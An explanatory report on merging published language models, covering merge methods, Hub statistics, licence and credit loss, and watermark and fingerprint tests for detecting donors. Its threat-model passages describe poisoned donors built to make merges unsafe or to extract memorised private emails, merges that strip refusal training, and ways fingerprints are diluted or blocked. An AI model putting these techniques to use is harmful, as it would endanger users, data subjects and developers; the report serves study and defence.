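# Risks of Merging Published AI Models: Unauthorised Reuse, Loss of Safety Training and Leakage of Training Data

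## How published models are merged and who is involved

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained neural networks into one network. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the network does with an input. A typical language model has several billion of them. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes the method as working directly on the weights, with no additional training data and little or no optimisation. The merged model is normally the same size as one of the original models, so it needs no more computing power to run. When the merge goes well, the merged model keeps most of the abilities of each original.

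### Open repositories, base models and donors

The models come mostly from the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can upload a model and others can download it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calls it the primary platform since 2019 for sharing open-weight models, meaning models whose weights are public. By July 2026 it held 2.9 million model repositories (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026). Someone who downloads a model today often cannot look up what its developer trained it on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

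A fairly small number of companies, such as Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral, train base models on huge amounts of text, which is expensive, and publish them. Other developers then fine-tune a base model, continuing its training on a much smaller dataset for a narrower purpose. For example, Llama-2-7B is a base model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. Meta itself fine-tuned it into Llama-2-7B-Chat, which holds conversations and declines harmful requests, and another team fine-tuned it into WizardMath-7B, which solves mathematics problems. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that makes a model refuse harmful requests and withhold private information.

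Someone who wants a single model that is good at mathematics and also careful about harmful requests could collect both datasets and train again. Merging is a shortcut. The two fine-tuned models serve as donor models, and a program combines their weights. Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, did this with exactly these two donors. Their best merge solved 50% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, against 52% for WizardMath and 18% for the chat model, and it refused harmful requests about as often as the chat model did. (They used only 50 questions for each test, so gaps of a few points mean little.)

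### Why models from one base fit together

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a broken one, even if both work well, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, one that responds to numbers and one that responds to names. Swapping them, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. But if the original network is averaged with the swapped copy, each unit becomes half number detector and half name detector, and does neither job. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network with H hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^H equivalent arrangements of its units. Two networks that start from different random weights have essentially no chance of ending up in the same arrangement.

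Fine-tuning both donors from a common base avoids the problem, because each unit largely keeps the function it learned in pretraining. Weights at the same position in the two donors therefore have roughly the same function.

Distance matters as well. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so donors from one base tend to stay in the same "loss basin", a region of weight settings where the model's error (its loss) is low throughout. A straight line between two points in the basin does not cross a high-error ridge. Song and Zheng give a bound for the midpoint between two models:

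loss(midpoint) − average loss of the two models ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, the double bars measure the distance between them, and L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The penalty is small when the two sets of weights are close together. But the bound is relative to the donors' average loss. If only one donor is good at something, such as refusing harmful requests, the bound allows the merged model to be much worse at it than that donor.

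### Weight averaging and task arithmetic

Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θ₁, θ₂, … θₙ for those of the donors. Weight averaging is the simplest method:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, where the α's add up to 1

Each α is a merge weight, the number that sets how much one donor contributes. Equal merge weights give the plain mean.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed working with the changes that fine-tuning made, rather than with the weights themselves. Subtracting the base model from a donor gives the donor's task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The merge adds the task vectors back to the base, each with its own merge weight λᵢ:

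θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

The original paper used one common λ for all donors and chose it by testing on held-out data. When the formula is multiplied out, the base model has the coefficient 1 − (λ₁ + … + λₙ), so if the λ's add up to 1, the base drops out and the method is identical to averaging the donors. If they add up to more than 1, the base gets a negative coefficient and the merged model lies further from the base than the average of the donors does.

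Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are typically close to orthogonal, meaning they point in nearly unrelated directions. This may be why adding one does little damage to the other. The overlap was largest for similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading photographed digits. Crisostomi adds a theoretical reason why changes from separate training runs can be combined. Under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient, the direction in which a training step would move the weights, so adding two task vectors resembles taking one large training step on both datasets.

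The merged model is still less accurate than the separate specialists, and the gap grows with the number of donors. In image-classification experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, merges of two donors kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, while the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

### TIES, DARE and SLERP

Part of that price comes from donors interfering with each other. One donor raises a weight, another lowers it, and the sum cancels out a change that mattered to the first. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such conflicts even between two donors, and more of them as donors were added. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

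1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes, by default the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. The researchers found that a donor with only its top 20% of changes performed about as well as with all of them.
2. **Elect sign.** For each weight, add up all the positive changes across the donors and all the negative ones. The sign with the larger total wins.
3. **Average what agrees.** For each weight, take the mean of the changes that have the winning sign. Ignore zeros and changes with the losing sign.

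The last step gives one merged task vector, τ_merged, and the final model is θ₀ + λτ_merged. On T5-large, a language model from Google, TIES reached an average score of 76.9, against 73.3 for task arithmetic. Separately fine-tuned models averaged 88.8, so TIES still fell 11.9 points short. The sign election depends on the size of the changes, not the number of donors, so one donor with unusually large changes can determine the sign of many weights.

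DARE, short for "drop and rescale", removes some of the changes in each task vector before another method combines the vectors, so that changes from different donors collide less often. It sets each change to zero at random with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, one change in ten is kept and becomes ten times as large, so the expected value of every change stays the same. Cong and colleagues call p the probability of *keeping* a change, but the factor 1/(1 − p) preserves the expected value only if p is the probability of dropping it.

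SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves from one donor's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line. When both donors are built from the same base model, their weights point in nearly the same direction, so the result almost equals a weighted average, as Bin Adil and Aamir note.

A model with only two weights is enough to see the difference between task arithmetic and TIES.

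| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Donor A | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Donor B | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Task vector of A | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Task vector of B | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Task arithmetic, merge weight 0.5 each | 1.1 | 2.25 |
| TIES without trimming, scale λ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Task arithmetic gives 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.1 for the first weight and 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.6) = 2.25 for the second. The merge weights are 0.5 each and add up to 1, so the result is also the plain average of A and B.

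The donors' changes have opposite signs for both weights. For the first weight, TIES keeps the positive sign because 0.4 outweighs 0.2, so only A's change survives, giving 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. For the second, it keeps B's positive change, giving 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3. The merge completely loses any benefit of B's change of −0.2 to the first weight. Yadav and colleagues recommend λ = 1 when there is no data for tuning, which would apply each retained change at full strength and give (1.4, 2.6).

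DARE's result depends on which changes it randomly removes. With p = 0.5, suppose it removes only B's change to the first weight. It then doubles the other three changes, and task arithmetic with merge weights of 0.5 gives (1.4, 2.5). The average over many random draws is again (1.1, 2.25). With only two weights, a single draw can be far from this average, but across billions of weights the errors tend to cancel.

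### What a merge takes in practice

Merging models does not require programming. MergeKit, an open-source toolkit from the US company Arcee, reads a short text file that lists the donor models, the method and the merge weights, and writes out the finished model. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) explains that the toolkit loads only the weights needed at each step, so it can run on a laptop with no graphics processor and limited memory. The developers also made a web version, where the user uploads the text file, enters a Hugging Face access token and a name for the new repository, and clicks "Merge". The program then uploads the merged model to the Hub automatically. According to the developers, people had merged thousands of models with MergeKit by 2024.

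Cong and colleagues timed MergeKit on their two 7-billion-weight donors. On one A800, a data-centre graphics processor from Nvidia, task arithmetic took 1 minute 24 seconds, and the slowest combination, DARE with TIES, took 1 minute 40 seconds. On an ordinary server processor, times ranged from 1 minute 43 seconds for task arithmetic to 12 minutes 40 seconds for TIES. These times exclude the search for good merge weights, which may take many attempts. Still, each attempt takes minutes, whereas the donors' developers had to assemble datasets and pay for training.

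A merged model can outperform the models it was made from. When Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model based on Llama-2-7B, with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the SLERP merge scored 39.2 on US medical licensing questions, compared with 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the merge scored 48.0, compared with 33.1 for Meditron and 46.4 for the chat model.

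MergeKit also handles some merges that the formulas above do not cover. In "frankenmerging", the user stacks whole layers from several models to make a larger one, such as the popular Goliath-120b. Researchers have also developed ways to merge independently trained models by first reordering their units, but Goddard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these methods were not yet as widely used.

Researchers also merge models that strangers have published. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues searched the Hub for fine-tuned models compatible with their own T5 models and found 427 candidates. Adding the best-performing task vector to each of four models raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) describes merging up to 12 public fine-tuned models for each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

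### How common merges are

The most detailed count comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*. They collected the metadata of every public model on the Hub on 25 June 2025, 1,817,398 in all. Of these, 540,838 declared that they derived from another model:

| Kind of derived model | Number | Share of derived models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 427,475 | 79.0% |
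| Quantised (compressed to lower numerical precision) | 100,564 | 18.6% |
| Merged | 12,799 | 2.4% |

Merges were about 0.7% of all models. Uploaders added an average of 222 merges a week over 17 weeks in the spring and early summer of 2025, and deleted 56. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used a similar snapshot of 1.86 million models and also found that merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of derivation.

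Merging is mostly done with language models. In Chen and colleagues' data, 94% of merges with a task label were for language tasks. Merging is also much more common in some model families than in others. It accounts for 18% of derivations in the large family descended from Mistral-7B-v0.1, but under 2% in the family of the image generator FLUX.1-dev.

These counts are too low because they rely on what uploaders choose to declare. Naming a model's parent on the Hub is optional and, as Bin Adil and Aamir stress, Hugging Face does not verify the entry. They cite an earlier finding that over 60% of models on the Hub document no parent, but some of those models have none, so the figure does not show how many parents go undeclared. Chen and colleagues' manual check of 378 frequently downloaded text-generation models is a better guide. Declared parents were correct 97.2% of the time, but only 68.5%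 of the models derived from another model declared it correctly. If the same share of merges were declared correctly, the real number in June 2025 would have been about 18,700. This is a rough guess, since the check covered only popular text models and gives no separate rate for merges.

People also merge models that are themselves merges. One of the longest ancestries that Chen and colleagues traced has 23 steps, all of them merges, and one model, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, lists 65 parents. They found that merging was the most frequent operation in 48.5% of all the chains of descent on the Hub. That figure is high partly because of how chains are counted, since a model with 65 parents sits on at least 65 of them. Even so, a donor model's weights can end up in models many merges removed from the one its developer published.

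### The parties and the three harms

A typical merge involves four parties. A developer fine-tunes a model and publishes it, usually under a licence. The person merging downloads several such models, called donors, combines them and often publishes the result. Users run the merged model, sometimes through an intermediary. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of developers who adapt, compress and repackage other people's models. The repository hosts both the donors and the merged models, and displays whatever the uploaders declare. One person can have more than one of these roles, since a merged model may later be used as a donor.

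*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three risks, which do not all involve the same attacker: the original developer is denied credit, safety is compromised, or sensitive information leaks.

In unauthorised reuse, the person merging models harms the developer of a donor model. Cong and colleagues describe an attacker who merges open models into a commercially valuable one and then falsely claims it as original work. The developer loses credit and possibly income, and the donor's licence terms may change or disappear. Someone who carelessly leaves the parent field blank also does much the same damage to the developer, and leaves users unsure what they may do with the model.

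Loss of safety training can happen without an attacker. Someone may merge a carefully trained chat model with a specialist model that has had little safety training, and the merged model refuses less often than the chat model did. This exposes users to harmful output and endangers anyone a user might then harm. The loss can also be deliberate. The person merging can add a harmful model to weaken a safe one, or a contributor can upload a donor model that looks useful and behaves well alone but is built to make any merge that includes it unsafe. In the second case, the person merging is also a victim.

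The third harm falls mainly on people whose messages, records or personal details were in a donor's training data, and who may never have heard of the model. Language models memorise some of what they train on. In an extraction attack, someone queries a model to make it output personal details or text from that data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the data, which can itself be damaging if the dataset is, for instance, a list of patients. Wang and colleagues describe a person who downloads a published model and merges it with others to extract such information. They also cite work in which the threat comes from a maliciously trained donor. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails, keeps that model private, merges it with a donor from the Hub and offers the result as a chat service. If the donor's contributor built it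 to bring out memorised text, the contributor can try to extract the emails by querying the service like any other user.

The appropriate defence depends on who the attacker is. A developer who hides an identifying mark in a donor model may later be able to prove that a merged model contains that donor, but the mark doesn't protect someone who downloads a sabotaged model and merges it. That person needs a way to inspect donors before merging, or a merging method that limits any one donor's influence on the result, though neither gives developers control over reuse of their models.

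## How licence terms and credit are lost in a merge

When developers publish a model, they choose a licence that lets anyone use it without asking, provided they keep to the licence's conditions. According to *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses* (Gupta, 2025), a licence can determine whether someone may publish a derivative work, whether they can later sell it, and what they owe the original developer. Reuse in a merge is unauthorised when the person merging does something a donor model's licence forbids or fails to do something it requires.

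### What the common licences allow

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted the licences of 605,367 models on the Hub into categories. The table groups these categories by what they mean for someone who wants to publish a merge.

| Type of licence | Examples | May someone publish a merge? | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Apache 2.0, MIT, CC BY | Yes, with credit | 62.8% |
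| Model licence | Llama, Gemma, OpenRAIL | Usually, if they pass on the terms | 19.0% |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC, CC BY-NC-SA | Yes, but not for commercial use | 2.9% |
| Copyleft or share-alike | GPL, CC BY-SA | Yes, under the same or compatible terms | 1.2% |
| Public domain | CC0 | Yes, without conditions | 0.4% |
| No derivatives | CC BY-ND, CC BY-NC-ND | No | 0.2% |
| Unclassified | | Depends on the text | 13.5% |

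Even permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, MIT and BSD require anyone who redistributes the work to include the full licence text and keep the copyright and attribution notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, point out that someone who omits these may fall outside the licence. Ordinary copyright then applies, and only the author can permit copying. By the same reasoning, nobody has permission to merge a model published without a licence.

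Model licences add rules about use. The research project BigCode, for example, released its model under a version of OpenRAIL. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares a modified version must impose the same or similar restrictions on use. They must also document it in a model card at least comparable to the original card.

Research on merge theft tends to start from the strictest licences. *Do Not Merge My Model!* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes "free riders" who merge models released under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 and profit from the result, and states that many models on the Hub have similarly restrictive licences. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) counted only 1,250 models with a licence that forbids both commercial use and derivatives. These models may be valuable, and the count doesn't show how often people merge them. But the developers of the great majority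 of donor models never forbade merging, so an unauthorised merge of those models would be one that leaves out credit or drops the licence terms.

### A merge of three donors with different licences

Suppose someone wants to merge three donors and upload the result to the Hub. All three donors come from one base model that has a permissive licence. Donor A is under Apache 2.0, donor B is under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, and donor C is under a company's model licence with the same terms as Google's Gemma licence.

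| Donor | What the publisher of the merge must do | What the licence rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A (Apache 2.0) | Include the licence text, keep A's notices, state prominently that the files have changed | Nothing that matters here |
| B (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0) | Credit B's developer | Commercial use, and sharing any adapted version |
| C (company licence) | Give every recipient a copy of the agreement | A list of uses, including sexually explicit content |

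The terms of A and C are compatible. Apache 2.0 lets a publisher add terms to a modified work as long as the notices stay, so a merge of A and C alone could be released under C's licence with A's notices included. Labelling the merge only "Apache 2.0" would drop C's terms. Apache 2.0's wording about changed "files" is awkward to apply to a merge. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a version of the wording for models that puts the notice of changes in the model card.

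The merged model cannot be published without permission from donor B's developer, whatever the other two licences allow. Version 4.0 of donor B's licence does let people make an adapted version for non-commercial purposes if they keep it to themselves, so they may merge the donors on a home computer but not upload the result. Running the merged model as a paid chat service would also break the non-commercial condition, even if the weights never left the company. Jewitt and colleagues call a conflict unresolvable when no licence for the finished work can satisfy the terms of every component. The only remedy they see is to choose a different component.

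If B were under CC BY-NC-SA, which allows derivatives under the same terms, the licences would still conflict, though less obviously. The publisher would have to release the merge under B's licence but also bind every recipient to C's agreement, which adds restrictions. Software developers can often avoid such a conflict by keeping components in separate files, each under its own licence. That doesn't work for a merge, because a single weight can combine changes from all three donors.

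In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced 19 ancestors of a merged model, NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, whose metadata lists only three parents. One ancestor brought in Meta's Llama 3 licence, another CC BY-NC 4.0, and a third CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Someone who read only the three parents' labels could easily miss terms that came from earlier models.

The invented example is also simpler than many real merges, because its base model has a permissive licence. Licences written by companies usually enter a merge through the base model. If the base is Llama 3, Meta's terms apply to every donor, and an Apache label on one of them is probably wrong. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, give the example of MixLoRA, which its developers published under Apache 2.0. They had fine-tuned it from Llama 2, which has Meta's own licence, on a dataset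 under CC BY-NC 4.0. So someone can comply with the label on every donor and still break the terms of a base model or dataset used to make one.

### How credit disappears

A merged model's weights are numbers arranged in the same way as those of its donors. In the two-weight example earlier, task arithmetic gave 1.1 for the first weight, but many other pairs of donors would give the same result. Comparing millions of weights with those of suspected donors can reveal more, but an ordinary user learns which models went into a merge only if the uploader lists them or publishes the MergeKit file.

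Uploaders often don't declare a model's parent. In the sample that Chen and colleagues checked by hand, 79 of the 201 models with no declared parent had one. The omission need not be an attempt to hide something, so a blank field is poor evidence of theft. Google's own gemma-2b-it, for example, had no link to the base model that Google had fine-tuned it from.

The Hub's design and documentation habits also make credit easier to lose. Laufer and colleagues note that each model has only one licence entry, so a merge of A and C can't display both sets of terms. They also found that a derived model's card is about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 127 deletions a week among models that others had built on, which left 528 later models untraceable each week. Even if an uploader credited a donor, the link stops working once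 the donor is deleted.

Repeated merging makes these problems worse. An uploader normally names only the direct parents, so a reader looking for an earlier donor has to follow the links back one by one. If the 68.5% rate of correct declarations in Chen and colleagues' sample held at every step, and omissions were independent, about 32% of three-step trails and 15% of five-step trails would be intact. The real figures could be higher, since careful uploaders may build on each other's work.

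The donor's contribution also shrinks with each merge. If each merge averages the previous model with one other donor in equal parts, the original donor's share falls to about 3% after five merges and 0.1% after ten. None of the licences in the example sets a minimum share below which its conditions lapse so, taken literally, they would still require credit for a donor whose influence is too small to notice.

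### What the repository studies measured

Several research groups have measured how licences change as people build on each other's models, but only Han and colleagues give separate licence figures for merges. They collected metadata for 908,449 Hub models with a declared parent or child, and ran eight automatic licence checks on the links between them. The table below includes adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains instead of changing the whole model.

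| Type of link | Parents with no licence | Derived models with no licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Quantisation | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |

Merges mostly lose their licence terms because the people who publish them don't state any. Derived models with no licence make relabelling under a permissive licence look rare, because they count towards the total but can't have been relabelled. Leaving them out raises the relabelling rate to about 8% for merges and 11% for fine-tunes, and makes the gap between the two much smaller.

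Han and colleagues also flagged 86.53% of merge links as conflicts, the highest rate of any link type. They counted a link as a conflict if the model at either end failed any of their checks, and a missing licence was enough to fail. The figure is therefore not the share of merges that break a licence. They describe the checks as signs of risk, not legal judgements.

The other studies concern derived models in general, or software that uses models:

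- Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child pairs, drawn from their snapshot of 1.86 million models, and found a difference in 14.98%. About 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering, which runs broadly from company licences and others that restrict use towards permissive and copyleft ones. Gemma's licence, for example, most often gave way to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Some changes are lawful, since Apache 2.0 itself allows new terms on a derivative, so 15% is not a rate of violations. The researchers concentrated on models with one parent and left merges for later work.
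- Chen and colleagues found no licence on 28.3% of their 378 popular models. The rate depends heavily on the sample. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counted 188,976 models without licence information and 128,157 with it, which makes about 60% without.
- Jewitt and colleagues followed models into applications in their 2025 study. They collected metadata on 1.6 million models, picked 9,112 with more than 20 "likes", and searched GitHub, a site for sharing program code, for software that used them. They then analysed the code to confirm that it actually loaded the model. This produced links to about 140,000 projects. Of the 362,424 links where they could compare licences, they judged 35.5% to be violations. Most of these (84.9%) went from a model licence to a permissive one.

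The 35.5% figure doesn't directly measure merges, and it may overstate the problem even for applications. It depends on the rules used to decide which licences are compatible. The European Commission's rules flagged only 3.2% of the links, partly because they don't cover model licences. A programmer can also put a permissive licence on their own code without claiming to relicense the model it loads. They would still have to include the model's terms, but comparing the two licence labels doesn't show whether they did.

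The 2026 study by Jewitt and colleagues checked the files themselves and found that, among 4,077 models with a permissive label, 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. This study did not single out merges either, but it means that someone merging models who wants to keep donor A's notices will often find that there are none.

### Whether a developer can own weights

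These conditions have force only if the licence binds the person merging, which usually depends on copyright. Whether copyright protects weights is uncertain. It generally protects what a human author creates, but a training program computes the weights, and no one chooses their individual values. A developer could reply that people choose the data, architecture and training settings that produce the weights.

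Published work disagrees on whether open-source licences suit model weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) argues that these licences cover the code that defines a model's architecture but not its weights, which are data and belong under open-data licences. Jewitt and colleagues (2026) treat models like other software components and regard the licence conditions as enforceable under copyright. Li and colleagues cite Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008) as an example of the misuse of open software. In that case, a US appeals court held that breaking the attribution conditions of an open-source licence could infringe copyright, but the case concerned program code written by people. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights.

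Without copyright, a licence might still work as a contract, but a contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Someone who clicked "accept" before downloading donor B may have made a promise to its developer, but someone who later downloads the merge has not. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders who need compliance to add contractual terms or gated access, which makes users accept conditions before they download. This helps with the first person to merge a model, but the gate does not apply to later downloads of the merge.

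The wording of many licences adds to the doubt. Duan and colleagues explain that GPL and Apache were written for software and don't define the things people do with models. They argue that someone could release a closed version of a model published under the GPL without breaking any term. The meaning of "derivative" also varies between licences. Under AGPL-3.0, a variant of the GPL, offering a work as an online service counts as conveying a derivative, but GPL-3.0 doesn't define that case. Duan and colleagues have drafted a set of licences specifically for models, and TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes another attempt, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW 1.1. These can make the terms of future releases clearer, but existing donor models keep their old terms unless their developers relicense them.

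### The case for free recombination

One can also argue that free recombination is the whole purpose of open release. More than 60% of the models in the 2025 licence count have permissive licences, so their developers agreed in advance that strangers could modify and sell their work. The MIT licence lists "merge" among the permitted acts, though its drafters had software in mind. Fine-tuners also benefit from this freedom, because someone else paid to train the base model and gave it away. Merging extends the benefit to people who have a laptop but no training budget, and many of them would be shut out if they had to negotiate with the developer of every donor model. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drift towards permissive licences happens because developers' preference for openness is stronger than their fear of legal enforcement.

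This is a good argument against demanding payment or a veto over merges of permissively licensed donors, but it does not justify leaving out their names. Credit is the main thing that permissive licences require in return, and listing the donors takes only a few lines. Credit also supports openness. *The Model Openness Framework* recommends that developers publish their datasets and documentation so that others can reproduce and check a model, which is much harder if nobody knows what went into it. The argument also does not apply to donor B, whose developer shared the model on the condition that nobody would publish altered versions.

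### Disputes over uncredited reuse

Accusations of uncredited reuse have become public several times. In June 2024 it emerged that the developers of Llama3-V had substantially copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models on one statistical measure of their weights, where unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

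In a third episode, the coding company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, without crediting it. Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence requires attribution for large-scale commercial use. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, an essay on a personal website, reports that Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership" and expressed support for open models. The essay leaves open whether Cursor had met the attribution requirement.

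None of these disputes was over a merge. The concern about uncredited merging rests on licence counts and on attacks that researchers consider plausible. The lack of a well-sourced dispute is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because developers may never find out that their model was used in someone else's merge.

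## How a developer can show that a merge contains their model

Uploaders often don't say which models they merged, so a developer who suspects that a merge contains their model has to find evidence in the merge itself. The developer can put a secret mark in the model before publishing it, then look for that mark in the merge. They can also compare the merge with the original and look for a similarity too close to be a coincidence. This second method also works for models already published without a mark.

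Which tests a developer can use depends on their access to the merged model. If it is on the Hub, anyone can download and examine its weights, but if a company runs it as a chat service, outsiders can only send questions and read the answers. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) assume in *MERGEPRINT* that people who misuse a model will usually keep the weights private, so they consider tests that need only queries more practical.

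### How watermarks and fingerprints work

A weight watermark consists of small, deliberate changes to the weights. One kind, quantisation watermarking, makes use of rounding. To save memory, people often convert a model's weights to 8-bit whole numbers, and many slightly different full-precision weights round to the same whole number. The owner places the watermark in three steps:

1. Choose a sentence to serve as the mark, such as "You have activated the watermark".
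2. Train the full-precision model to reply with this sentence.
3. During training, keep every weight within the range that rounds to its original whole number.

The 8-bit version still works normally, because its weights are the same as before. To check a suspect model, the owner loads it at full precision and counts the replies that contain the sentence. The check normally requires a copy of the weights.

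Merging disturbs the small changes that carry the watermark. Suppose the watermark moves a weight from 3.1 to 3.4, both of which round to 3, and another donor has 2.9 in the same position. An equal merge gives 3.15, compared with 3.0 without the watermark. The merge has halved the watermark's change from 0.3 to 0.15 and mixed in the other donor's own changes. The watermark depends on a great many of these changes acting together, so weakening them all may be enough to stop it working.

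A trained-in fingerprint is a secret question with a secret answer. Many later studies use a method called Instructional Fingerprint as their point of comparison. It works as follows:

1. Make each question by stringing together 8 to 15 words chosen at random from a list, and pick an unrelated answer, such as the Japanese word for hedgehog.
2. Fine-tune the model until it has memorised the pairs.
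3. Publish the model and keep the pairs secret.
4. Put the questions to a suspect model and count how often it gives the answer.

The owner needs only query access for the last step. The memorised pairs are part of the donor's task vector, so a merge scales them down along with everything else the donor learned. The fingerprint survives if the secret answer is still the merged model's most likely reply.

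Some watermarks are in the program that picks each word from the model's probabilities, not in the weights. Merging does not affect these, but Cong and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads a model can run it with a different program.

### The first test on merged models

Cong and colleagues made two marked versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one with a quantisation watermark and one with an Instructional Fingerprint. They merged each with an unmarked WizardMath-7B, using task arithmetic and TIES, with and without DARE, at nine merge weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Before merging, the watermark appeared in 98% of replies to 200 prompts, and the fingerprint appeared in the replies to all eight of its prompts.

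They then looked at the merges that someone might want to use, defined as those with at least 70% of the chat model's refusal rate and 70% of WizardMath's accuracy. Six watermarked merges met this standard, and the watermark appeared in at most 22.5% of their replies, well below the 50% the researchers required. The watermark survived better in merges that were nearly useless. In one DARE-TIES merge it appeared in every reply, but the model refused only 2% of harmful requests and solved 2% of the mathematics problems, because it mostly repeated the watermark sentence.

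The fingerprint appeared in all eight replies from every fingerprinted merge that met the standard. It remained even when DARE kept only 10% of the chat model's changes. When DARE kept 5%, the merged model lost both the fingerprint and its abilities.

These results come from eight fingerprint prompts and one pair of models, and they depend on the thresholds the researchers chose for which merges to count. One merge gave the secret answer to only six of the eight prompts, but it did not count because it solved 18 of 50 mathematics problems, one fewer than required. The fingerprint also disappeared completely from plain task-arithmetic merges in which the chat model had a merge weight of 0.3 or less. Those merges did not count because they refused too few harmful requests, but someone who wanted only a little of the chat model's behaviour might still use one.

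### Training a fingerprint to survive merging

A developer could make a fingerprint tougher by simulating merges during training, but can't know which donors a stranger will choose. Yamabe and colleagues use the base model as a stand-in for all of them. Their method, MergePrint, trains the fingerprint on a simulated merge:

θ_simulated = θ₀ + α(θ_owner − θ₀)

With α = 0.1, the simulated merge contains only a tenth of the owner's task vector. If even this weakened version gives the secret answer, a real merge probably will too, although the formula leaves out interference from other donors. The method has three steps:

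1. Choose a one-word answer, such as "transformer", and start with a random string of about 174 characters as the question.
2. Change the string piece by piece so that the answer becomes likelier in a simulated merge with α = 0.3 but stays unlikely in the base model.
3. Adjust the owner's weights until a simulated merge with α = 0.1 gives the answer.

The question nearly works by the end of step 2, so step 3 needs only 18 small training updates, which take about seven minutes. The fingerprint changed WizardMath's benchmark scores by an average of 0.15 points, compared with 0.92 for Instructional Fingerprint.

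When the researchers merged the marked WizardMath with Llama-2-7B-Chat using task arithmetic or TIES, the fingerprint appeared every time, even at a merge weight of 0.1. When they marked the chat model instead, the fingerprint appeared 86% of the time at that weight with task arithmetic and 100% with TIES. The fingerprint also survived equal merges of up to seven models, except in TIES merges that included Swallow-7B, a model with extra training on Japanese text.

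The fingerprint failed in one other case, when the researchers marked Abel-7B, a mathematics model, and used TIES to merge it with Shisa-7B, a Japanese-language model. The fingerprint was present at a merge weight of 0.1 but gone at 0.3 and above. Yamabe and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the merge had also lost Abel's ability in mathematics and nobody would want it. That is convincing at 0.5 and above, where accuracy was 6% or less. It is less convincing at 0.3, where the merge still scored 20%, about half of what the best merges of these two models achieved.

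### Using many fingerprints, or more natural ones

A host (whoever runs the merged model as a service) can easily spot a fingerprint question made of random words or characters. Once the owner has publicly used a fingerprint as proof, other hosts can block it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses thousands of fingerprints whose questions are ordinary sentences.

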